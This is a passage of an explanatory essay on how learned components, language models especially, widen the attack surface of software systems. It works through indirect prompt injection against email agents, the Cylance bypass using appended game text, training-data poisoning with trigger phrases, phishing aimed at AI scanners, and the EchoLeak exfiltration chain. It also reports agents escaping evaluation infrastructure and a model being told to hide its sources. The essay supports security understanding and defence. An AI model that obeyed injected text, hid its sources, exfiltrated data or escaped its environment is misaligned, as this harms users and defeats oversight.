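# How machine-learning components change the attack surface of conventional software systems

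## Attack surface, and what a learned component adds to it

A software system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can send data in, get data out or make the system act. Examples include a login form, a network port, a file that the program opens at start-up and a button that issues a refund. The concept was developed for conventional software, which follows rules that someone wrote. Many systems now also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data. Spam filters and malware detectors have worked this way for years. More recently, companies have put language models, which take in text and produce text, inside email programs, help desks and coding tools. A learned component adds a few new points to the attack surface, but its larger effect is to change what an attacker can do with the existing ones.

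### Entry points, channels and data items

Michael Howard of Microsoft first used the notion of an attack surface informally for Windows. He listed the features that attackers often exploited, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, gave each a weight and added up the weights. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) replaced the expert's list with a definition of the attack surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M is the set of entry and exit points, which are the routines in the program that receive data from outside or send data out. C is the set of channels, such as sockets, used to connect to the system. I is the set of untrusted data items, which are stored items such as files, cookies and database records that both the system and an outsider can access.

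Entry points can be indirect. If a web server's login routine passes a typed username to an authentication module, the module is also an entry point, even though no outsider calls it directly. An attacker can also cause damage without being connected when it happens, by writing to a file that the system will read next week.

Manadhata and Wing also prove that if a new version of a program only adds routines, channels or data items to the old one, the set of potential attacks strictly grows. They count any run in which data crosses into or out of the system as a potential attack, so a program with a large surface may still have few actual vulnerabilities. They weight each routine, channel or data item by the damage an attacker could do through it relative to the effort of getting access to it, so a routine that runs with full administrator rights counts for more than one that does not.

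A trust boundary is the point in a system where data from a less trusted source reaches more trusted code or authority. Conventional programs usually guard it with a deterministic check, which is ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input and whose rule anyone with the code can read.

### A program that routes customer email

For example, a shop might receive all its customer email at one address and need to sort it into queues for billing, deliveries and complaints. The first version of its program uses fixed rules. A message goes to billing if the subject line contains "refund", and to deliveries if the body contains an order number in the right format. A person sorts the rest. The second version sends the whole email to a language model with an instruction to choose a queue, and acts on the answer. A natural next step is to let the model look up orders and draft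 replies. A model whose output causes actions through tools like these is an agent.

| What an attacker might reach | Rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the email | Can trigger only the branches someone wrote | Any word may affect the answer |
| Training data | None | The texts from which the developer fitted the model |
| Model file | None | A large file of numbers, and the code that loads it |
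| Retrieved documents | None | Help pages, old tickets and attachments placed next to the email |
| Tools | Moving a message to one of three queues | The same, plus order look-up, outgoing mail and whatever else the shop connects |
| Stored access tokens (secrets that let one program act in another without a password) | One, for the mailbox | One for each connected service |

Few attackers can reach every part of the attack surface. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by the access they have. Poisoning the training data requires influence over what the developer collects, and planting a malicious model file requires access to the supply chain. Controlling an email, web page or PDF that the system will later read requires almost no access, and every customer of the shop already has enough. The older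 threats also remain. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a hospital assistant and finds stolen credentials and intercepted traffic on the same attack paths as manipulated prompts. It treats every flow of data across the assistant's eight security boundaries as a possible way in.

The tools row grows fastest. According to *AgentRedBench* (2026), outsiders can write into every service an agent reads from, and attackers can hijack every service it acts through. The harmful text arrives through one service and causes harm through another. A rule-based router could have just as many services attached, but the text of an incoming email would not affect which of them the program used unless a programmer had written a branch for it.

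Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) conclude in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model usually gives attackers a way to reach an existing flaw rather than creating a new one. If an online shop's database will run any command the model composes, a customer can ask in plain English for something that no web form would have let them type. The study tested an application with seven different models in five attack scenarios, and susceptibility varied a good deal between models. The application therefore determines which attacks are possible, while the choice of model affects how often they succeed.

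*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through a case very close to the router. A lone developer runs a booking platform and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to handle support email. A malicious customer sends a message with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent reads them, queries the other customers' records and sends the results out. *MATRA* scores this risk at 9, "very high" on its scale. Cutting the agent's command line off from the network leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send email, or can place the stolen data in the address of an image that the developer's chat program fetches automatically. Only a list of permitted recipients together with a filter on such addresses brings the score down to 3. These scores are expert judgements on a coarse scale, so the routes by which data could leave are more informative than the numbers.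 The likelihood of the injection itself stays high under every control, because the agent's job is to read customer email.

### Random output and unspecified behaviour

People often explain this by calling language models "probabilistic", but they use the word for two different properties, and only one of them matters much to an attacker.

The first is randomness. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. Raising τ spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same response, as *SecInfer* (2025) notes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) similarly describes a trained model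 as a fixed function from input text to a probability distribution. Hosted models still vary a little at temperature zero, partly because the server processes many users' prompts together, but this is an engineering problem that one can suppose solved.

The second property is that nobody has specified the behaviour. Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the rule-based router splits complaints between two clerks by a coin toss. Its output is random, but a programmer allowed both outcomes, and no wording of an email can produce a third. If the model-based router runs at temperature zero on perfect hardware, the same email lands in the same queue every time, but nobody has written down which emails lead to which queue. An attacker who finds a wording that makes the model mark a message "refund approved" can reuse it. If anything, repeatability helps the attacker, who can rehearse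 on a private copy of the model. *ToolTweak* (2025), which describes an attack on the way agents choose their tools, ran its target models at temperature zero throughout.

Testing cannot fill the gap. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate in *SoK* that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible injected texts of 50 tokens. Most of these do nothing for an attacker. Even in two public attack competitions, only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their goal. But a customer with a grievance can send many emails and needs only one to work.

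Manadhata and Wing define an error as a departure from the specification and a vulnerability as an error that an attacker can exploit, and they concede that programmers rarely write formal specifications. The shop's page of rules has no specification either, but its code can stand in for one, because a reader can trace which words lead to which branch, decide that a branch is wrong and change the line. A reader cannot do this with the model's file of numbers. The closest thing the model has to a specification is the instruction to choose the right queue, and *Specifications* (2024) observes that most such task descriptions are ambiguous, partly because people write them in natural language. When the model misroutes an email, it may therefore be unclear whether any rule has been broken.

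The same gap can cause harm without an attacker. In a second scenario from Van hamme and colleagues, the developer makes a routine request, and the agent writes a database update but omits the condition that would limit it to one record. The update corrupts bookings across the platform and triggers mistaken refunds.

### Commands and data in one stream

The best-known attack on language models is prompt injection, in which the model treats an attacker's text as an instruction. The injection is "indirect" when the text arrives inside content the model was asked to read, such as a customer's email. People usually explain prompt injection by comparing it to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old.

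Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose the rule-based router looks up each sender's name among the shop's orders, and a careless programmer builds the command by pasting the name into a line of SQL. A customer who enters a fragment of SQL as a name can then get the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the command with a blank for the name, and the database works out the command's structure before the name goes into the blank. The database can then treat the name only as a value, whatever it contains, so nobody has to recognise malicious names.

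The model-based router also pastes the customer's email after its instruction, but it has no placeholder to keep the two separate. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He writes that a database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a candidate's CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve the candidate for interview. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

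He proposes to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He recommends dropping the model's privileges to those of any party whose text it is processing, a rule that comes from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the shop's model could still choose queues for strangers' emails, but could not look up other people's orders while doing so.

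Model developers try to mark the difference by ranking the channels a model reads. Their documents place the system's own instructions near the top and, as Damianakis and Psounis summarise them, give no authority to web pages, retrieved documents or tool output. Developers train the model to follow this ranking, but nothing enforces it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds, even when it is labelled as coming from another source.

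*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) disagrees somewhat with the NCSC post on classification. It places prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection and buffer overflows (attacks in which data spills into memory that controls the program), because in each case one channel carries both control and data. But it finds the same practical difference as the post, that SQL has a grammar a parser can use to tell code from data and natural language has no such grammar.

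Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a conditional version of the NCSC's "may never" claim. A standard model uses one table to convert every token it reads into a vector, a list of numbers. Any method that tries to tell from such a vector whether the text came from a trusted source must err with probability at least ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when trusted and untrusted text produce entirely different vectors and less than 1 when they overlap at all. They do overlap, because words like "should" and "write" occur in both. The argument is weaker for the model's later internal states, which depend on context, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of proving it. They also exempt several designs, including models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted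 text, and systems in which an outside program decides which tools may run. The word "inherently" is therefore more accurate for the usual architecture than for every system that includes a language model.

The most direct challenge, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), predates the post. It changes the architecture so that each token marked as data gets a rotated version of its usual vector. From the first step, the model therefore receives a different vector for "refund" in a customer's email than for "refund" in the shop's instructions. Averaged over the models tested, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal) fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one test and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. So a model can distinguish data from instructions to some extent, and dedicated safety training, which these models lacked, might lower the rate further. But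 the protection is partial, whereas a correct parameterised query would reduce the success rate of SQL injection to zero.

Better marking would also leave a problem that databases never had. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, points out that a useful agent often has to follow instructions it finds while working. When a customer writes "please send it to my new address", the data contains an instruction that the shop wants carried out. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past the separation of instructions from data inside the model, and it recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it. In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis described broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. The NCSC's conclusion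 has held up, even if its reasoning applies a little less universally than the post suggests.

### Deceiving people, and AI on either side of an attack

Long before language models, attackers used social engineering on staff to get past trust boundaries. Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access or taking an action that helps an attacker. Phishing is social engineering by deceptive message, and voice phishing uses the telephone. When investigators reconstruct a breach, they record the initial access vector, which is how the attacker first got into the victim's systems. Phishing is one such vector.

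OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI, and its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. The latter reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers, that worked half the time in testing. The email reads like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring, but mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles. OpenAI compares the model to a human customer-service agent who can grant refunds. The employer expects some callers to lie successfully, so it uses ordinary software to cap the amount. The comparison is a good guide to defence, but it explains the cause less well, because a model can mistake text it is reading for instructions, which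 a clerk reading a letter aloud would not do.

Attackers can also use AI as a tool, which is easy to confuse with an attack on AI. If a fraudster has a language model write a convincing email to a billing clerk, the target is the clerk, and the attack would work the same way if the shop had no AI. If the fraudster writes a message by hand to the shop's router, the target is the AI. The first case makes an old attack easier, while the second depends on a point in the attack surface that the shop itself added. An attack can be both, as when one model writes the text that deceives another, and breach statistics sometimes count the two kinds together. At least one incident fits neither description. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents that OpenAI was running in internal evaluations, with some of their safeguards reduced, escaped through shared infrastructure and compromised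 systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

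## A learned malware filter defeated by harmless text: Cylance in 2019

In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that it could get malicious programs past Cylance, an antivirus product built around a neural network, by adding text from a video game to the end of them. The programs still ran. The text changed the evidence used for Cylance's verdict but gave Cylance no instructions, so this was not prompt injection.

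### How a learned filter scores a file

Older antivirus programs detect malware by comparing files against a list of signatures from known malware. A signature may be a checksum of the whole file or a sequence of bytes within it. This check is deterministic and works well for malware that analysts have already listed. But changing a single byte gives the file a new checksum, so attackers can produce unlisted variants faster than analysts can list them.

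A learned filter first extracts measurements, called features, from a file. A model fitted to a large collection of malicious and harmless files combines the features into a score, and the product blocks the file if the score falls on the malicious side of a threshold. The filter doesn't need an exact match, so a file can differ from every known sample and still score as malicious. In Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the researchers changed one byte of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, and Cylance still scored it at −852 on a scale from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). They reckoned that this alone put Cylance ahead of more than half of its competitors.

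Cylance described each file with 7,000 numbers, called features. Its code checked, for instance, whether the file's internal checksum was correct, and counted the functions the file used that can insert code into other programs. It also compared the file's timestamp with 3,523 ranges of dates. Each finding raised or lowered some of the features. The model then reduced the features to 256 numbers, those to another 256, and those to a single score.

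### Text from a game

The researchers began with Cylance's log, which recorded the score of each file Cylance blocked. They then wrote a small program that called Cylance's scoring code, so they could score any file in private and as often as they liked.

While reading that code, they found that Cylance checked every piece of text in a file against a large table, and that each match changed the features. Text is easy to add to a program, whereas most other features are hard to change without breaking it. But the table held only scrambled versions of the text, so they could not tell from it which words would help malware get past the filter.

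The researchers found a clue in a separate part of the product, a list of a few dozen exceptions that could override the model for particular families of programs. One entry had the name of an online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had once blocked the game by mistake and had later retrained the model in a way that favoured it. They bought the game, which they later revealed was Rocket League, extracted about 5 MB of text from its main program and added it to the end of the altered Mimikatz. This raised the file's score from −852 to 999.

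They cut the addition down to 60 KB by comparing the game's text with Cylance's table. It worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. They then tried it on 384 malicious files from online collections. When they added the text several times, the average score rose to 750 and Cylance marked 340 of the files (88.54%) as harmless. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gives the share as "over 83%", probably because it counts the files with the text added only once.

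Three days after the disclosure, Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), replied that the technique was "not a universal bypass" and that it got past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". However, the researchers had run modified files on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and nothing had stopped the files. That weakens the reply, at least for the files and settings they tried. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) adds that Cylance's internal tests found a 50% success rate, and that at either rate an attacker would need little effort and no ability to rewrite the malware.

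### A toy score

A much simpler filter shows why this works. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the file's features, S = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. As with Cylance, low scores indicate malware, and the filter blocks any file that scores below zero.

| Feature | Weight | Original malware | Malware with game text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts code into other programs | −5 | −5 | −5 |
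| Reads stored passwords | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Has a correct checksum | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Pieces of text known from harmless programs | +0.02 each | 0 | 600 pieces: +12 |
| **Score** | | **−8 (blocked)** | **+4 (allowed)** |

The attacker cannot remove the first two rows without defeating the malware's purpose, but can add to the fourth row freely. In this example, 401 pieces of text are enough. The malware still runs because a Windows program starts with a header that lists which parts of the file to load and where to begin, and Windows does not load bytes that come after the last of those parts. Cylance's model was more complex than a simple sum, but for most of the files tested, harmless features outweighed harmful ones in much the same way.

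The toy score also shows why the flaw is hard to fix. If the developer caps the contribution of text at +5, the malware in the table scores −3 and the filter blocks it again. But a less suspicious malicious file that starts at −4 would still score +1 and get through. Ignoring text would stop this attack, but the filter might then block harmless programs, such as the game, because it could no longer count their text as evidence in their favor.

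BlackBerry's repair added checks for tampering to the code that extracts features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published text from working and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on attacks against image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder.

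In September, BlackBerry announced in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that it had asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to test the corrected product. The next day, Skylight Cyber published the 60 KB of text and reported that the trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that it had fixed the business edition, but they had no way to check.

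A written rule is often easier to evade than Cylance was, but the evasion is also easier to fix and harder to reuse. If malware gets past a signature, an analyst can examine it and add a new signature, which leaves the verdicts on other files almost entirely unchanged. The attacker then has to start again, separately for each malicious program. Skylight Cyber's experienced researchers wrote that their earlier bypasses had always been specific to one program and had taken time and expertise. Against Cylance, one block of text worked on most of the files they tried. Repairing the model was also a bigger job than adding a signature, because a change to its weights can change the score of any file.

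Attackers had always been able to add useless bytes to a program, but a signature that looks for a piece of the malicious code would ignore them. In Cylance's model, those bytes could affect whether the program was classified as malware.

### Poisoning the training data

Skylight Cyber changed the files that Cylance's model scanned, not the model itself. An attacker who can influence the training data can change the model, which is known as poisoning. Poisoning a spam filter may take very little access, because some filters retrain regularly on incoming mail and anyone can send mail.

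In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word a score of s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that do. It adjusts the scores of rare words, then combines the most informative scores to classify the email as legitimate, unsure or spam.

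Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam emails and 50 of the legitimate ones. Using percentages, the word's score is 0.2/(0.2 + 1.0), or about 0.17, so the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain "invoice" and tens of thousands of other ordinary words. The user correctly labels them as spam, and the filter retrains. "Invoice" now appears in 111 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.69. The scores of the other ordinary words rise in the same way.

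In the experiments, 101 such emails made up 1% of the training mail. When they contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Emails containing an English dictionary did less damage, because a dictionary lacks the slang and misspellings of real emails. The attacker wants to make the filter so annoying that the user turns it off and all the spam gets through.

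Nelson and colleagues also tested a less noticeable attack, in which a company sends a customer spam containing words that a competitor's bid is likely to use, so that the customer won't see the bid. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words correctly changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted emails.

The dictionary attack was less subtle than the 1% figure makes it look, because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together. Nelson and colleagues also found a defence, which was to check, before training on a message, whether adding it to a small sample of mail made the filter worse. In a preliminary test, this check caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. But it could not detect the emails aimed at a single bid, because these do no visible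 harm until the bid arrives.

Language models learn from much more text, most of it from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few malicious pages could still affect a model trained on that much text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

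The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to carry out harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

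This looks like the opposite of the SpamBayes result, where the attacker's share of the mail matters. If the inbox in the example held 100,000 emails in the same proportions, 101 attack emails would raise the score of "invoice" only to about 0.29. The results probably differ partly because the attacks have different aims. The dictionary attack has to overturn what the filter has learned about common words, and more clean mail means more evidence to overturn. A trigger is a phrase that hardly ever occurs in clean text, so extra clean text provides no evidence against it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

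The experiments undermine the assumption that a larger training set protects a model by diluting the poisoned examples, but they do not show that 250 web pages could plant a trigger in a commercial assistant. Developers train such models further to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the trigger would survive this. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a trigger that makes an agent misuse its tools might take more examples. Finally, 13 billion parameters is small for a current model.

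### Whether real attackers do this

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals usually have easier options. A gradient measures how much each small change to an input would move a model's score. Thousands of academic papers use gradients or similar tools to find tiny changes that reverse the model's decision. This normally requires the model itself or a good imitation of it, and most attackers have neither.

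Their main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 it examined hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 that someone might have designed to confuse the detector. Attackers had used crude tricks, such as blurring the logo (23 pages), cropping images (20) and leaving out the company's name (16). Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to defeat software that reads text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that the attackers used gradients, since they could only be certain by asking them. Their sample also excludes any page designed so well that the detector confidently passed it, because such a page would not have been marked as uncertain.

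They also describe how Facebook filters spam. Before any model analyses a post's content, other layers check whether a script is posting it, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like a normal user's. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it, which makes it hard to learn from repeated attempts. A public contest in 2021, by contrast, let entrants query seven phishing detectors as often as they liked, and four teams got all ten of their pages past all seven. The winners needed only 320 queries, but two people spent 42 days on the attack. The third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries but took 12 days. For a criminal who pays for labour, the third-placed attack might well have been cheaper.

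The argument is therefore about how much effort an attack takes, and the Cylance case fits it well. Skylight Cyber's researchers said that they were not AI experts, and they defeated the filter by adding harmless text to malware. A more patient attacker may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) made the same point about software that watches networks for intruders, where there was still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients.

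Since 2025, however, security companies have found malware and phishing emails containing text written for AI-based scanners. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, in June 2025. It contained a message telling any AI that examined it to forget its instructions and report no malware. The message failed against both OpenAI models Check Point tried, o3 and GPT-4.1, and the program looked like an unfinished experiment. A phishing email from September 2025 was a real attack. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, it posed as a Booking.com invoice and carried hidden text telling a language model to classify it as benign.

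Most of the cases that the email security company Sublime sees are closer to Cylance. Bertiger and Wescott's *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media* (May 2026) describes a fake cloud-storage warning with part of a real Adidas newsletter hidden inside it at a font size of zero. Another phishing email, about health insurance, contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Neither passage contained instructions for the scanner. The attackers apparently hoped that enough innocent text would outweigh the suspicious parts. This is the trick from the toy score, though Bertiger and Wescott call it indirect prompt injection. It is older than Cylance. Nelson and colleagues cited work from 2004 on adding common words to spam, so some of this padding may be meant for ordinary spam filters rather than language models.

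Attempts to instruct the model directly are rarer. Bertiger and Wescott estimate that they make up less than 1% of what they see. A month later, Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, described one such email from the same company's records. Below a fake document link and a long blank space, it had a paragraph that imitated technical data from a web browser. Parts of the paragraph were in the first person, as if the scanner's model had written them, apparently so that the model would treat the paragraph as its own reasoning and ignore the phishing link above.

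Sublime's system caught all three of these emails. Wescott said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* that he had seen a few dozen different examples of hidden padding in a single week, but said of the tactic, "We did not see it work". Sublime sells the system, and is unlikely to learn about an email that the system passed and no customer reported. The reports are good evidence that criminals now write for AI-based scanners, but they cannot show how often the tactic works.

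## An email that could make an office assistant leak files: EchoLeak in 2025

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a firm's internal data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. The employee did not have to open the email. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public register of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published the details in June. Unlike the trick against Cylance, EchoLeak was a prompt injection.

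### How Copilot finds its answers

The language model inside Copilot was trained on general text, so it lacks information about a particular customer's staff or projects. Before it answers a question, a search program looks through the employee's work data and adds relevant passages to the model's input, next to the question. Microsoft calls this grounding and lists emails, files, chats and meetings among the sources. Researchers usually call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions, so it can find anything that person could open but nothing else.

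Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave the company gives. The search might return a page of the staff handbook, an old chat with the HR department and an email that mentions leave. The model receives one long text containing Microsoft's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the question and these three passages. It has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are only reference material.

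Searches of this kind often compare meanings instead of words. A small model converts each stored passage into a vector in such a way that passages on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The search converts the question too, and returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity to it:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, and the result is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025), who heads the team that found the flaw, assumes for simplicity that Copilot's search works like this but notes that it may not.

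Only employees can type questions into Copilot, but anyone can email them. Before Copilot, an email from a stranger did nothing until somebody opened it. Once a search program feeds the mailbox to a model, every stored message is a possible input. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the messages are untrusted data items.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The attacker first needs the email to turn up in a search, but doesn't know what the employee will ask. A short email about one subject has one vector, and only questions with nearby vectors will retrieve it. To match more questions, the attacker can send many emails, or one long email that the search program will cut into separate passages.

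In tests on one of OpenAI's vector models, the researchers found that adding random characters to a text, or swapping letters for similar-looking symbols, could lower its similarity to the original to 0.7. That is less than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. A language model would probably still understand the altered text, so an attacker could use altered copies of one message to match a wide range of questions. The researchers could not tune this method for Copilot without knowing which vector model it used. Instead they wrote one long email that repeated the same instructions under a series of headings on personnel matters. In their demonstration Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no figure for how often.

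Between the search and the model, Microsoft had placed a classifier, itself a learned component, that was meant to recognise prompt injections and keep them out. The researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. More examples would presumably help, but ordinary office emails often ask the recipient to do something, and a request that is harmless when a colleague reads it can be harmful when Copilot does. A classifier that blocked every request would block much of the mail that employees want Copilot to read.

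Once the email was in the model's input, its instructions directed the model to find the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. An address can carry data because a server normally logs every request. If a browser requests an image called salary-52000.png, the server's log then contains the salary, even if the image doesn't exist. The attacker only needs the employee's computer to make the request.

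Microsoft had anticipated this as well, and used ordinary code to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which allows a link in two forms. The address can come right after the words to be clicked, or the words can be followed by a label, with the address given elsewhere next to the same label. The code removed only the first form, so an attack could still work if the employee clicked a link. To remove the need for a click, the researchers had Copilot write an image in the labelled form, because browsers load images automatically.

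Another piece of ordinary code still stopped the browser from loading the image. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser could load images, and the attacker's server was not on it. The list had about thirty entries, most of them Microsoft's own services. The researchers searched the approved domains for one that would pass a request on. They found a SharePoint service that would, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, with no invitation needed. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams sent the request on to the attacker with the stolen data in the address.

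Copilot usually names the documents behind an answer, which might have led the employee to the strange email. The researchers prevented this by including an instruction in the email telling Copilot not to mention it. Source citations were in effect another learned safeguard, since they relied on the model to report its own sources. *EchoLeak*, a case study based on the published material (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), suggests that the employee would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image.

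Both of the safeguards written in ordinary code therefore failed, so deterministic checks are not automatically secure. But a programmer can state exactly what went wrong. The code that removed links missed one documented link format, and the list of allowed domains included a service that would forward requests anywhere. Each of these mistakes has a definite fix, unlike the classifier's mistakes.

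The model also made it harder for the ordinary code to prevent leaks. Web developers have long known that an automatically loaded image can reveal information, and many email programs block outside images for that reason. In EchoLeak, the image appeared in an answer written by the company's own assistant, in a window that outsiders could not normally write to. After a successful injection, the attacker could choose part of that answer, so every formatting feature of the window became a possible way to send data out.

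Willison (2025), a developer who has written about prompt injection for years, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. It has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. What was new was that the attack got through several safeguards in a widely used product without a click, which qualifies Aim's claim to the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI product. The term "zero-click" is also slightly inexact, because the employee had to ask Copilot something that brought up the email.

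Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips labelled links and embedded images from incoming outside mail, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep such mail out of some answers. The second change addresses the cause more directly, but it makes Copilot less useful for some tasks. For example, an employee who asks for a summary of a negotiation wants Copilot to read what the other side wrote.

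### A phishing email to the same employee

An attacker could instead have sent the employee a phishing email with a link to a fake sign-in page. This works only if the employee opens the email, believes it, follows the link and types in a password. Many companies also require a code from a phone, which the attacker has to capture too. The employee can become suspicious at any stage, and someone who notices too late can still report the attack.

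EchoLeak did not depend on any decision by the employee. According to Ravia, no user behaviour or setting available to administrators would have prevented it. Training staff to distrust strange emails would have been useless, because the attack targeted Copilot rather than the employee. The email only had to reach the model and affect its output, and it did not need a convincing story to do so.

Phishing can expose more data than EchoLeak did, because a stolen password may open the whole mailbox and let the attacker search it until someone changes the password. EchoLeak exposed what was in the model's input when Copilot retrieved the email, which included the conversation so far, the documents retrieved for that question and some background details such as names. Reddy and Gujral write at one point that the email could make Copilot access internal files. In Ravia's account, the attacker got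 secrets from material that Copilot had already collected for the employee, and so had little control over which files were exposed. A finance director preparing a takeover could therefore have leaked far more than an employee asking about parental leave.

An email that deceives one employee may not deceive another, and a company has to keep training its staff. Copilot, by contrast, runs the same software for many customers, so an attack that worked on one company would probably have worked on others, but Microsoft protected all of them with one fix.

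### The confused deputy

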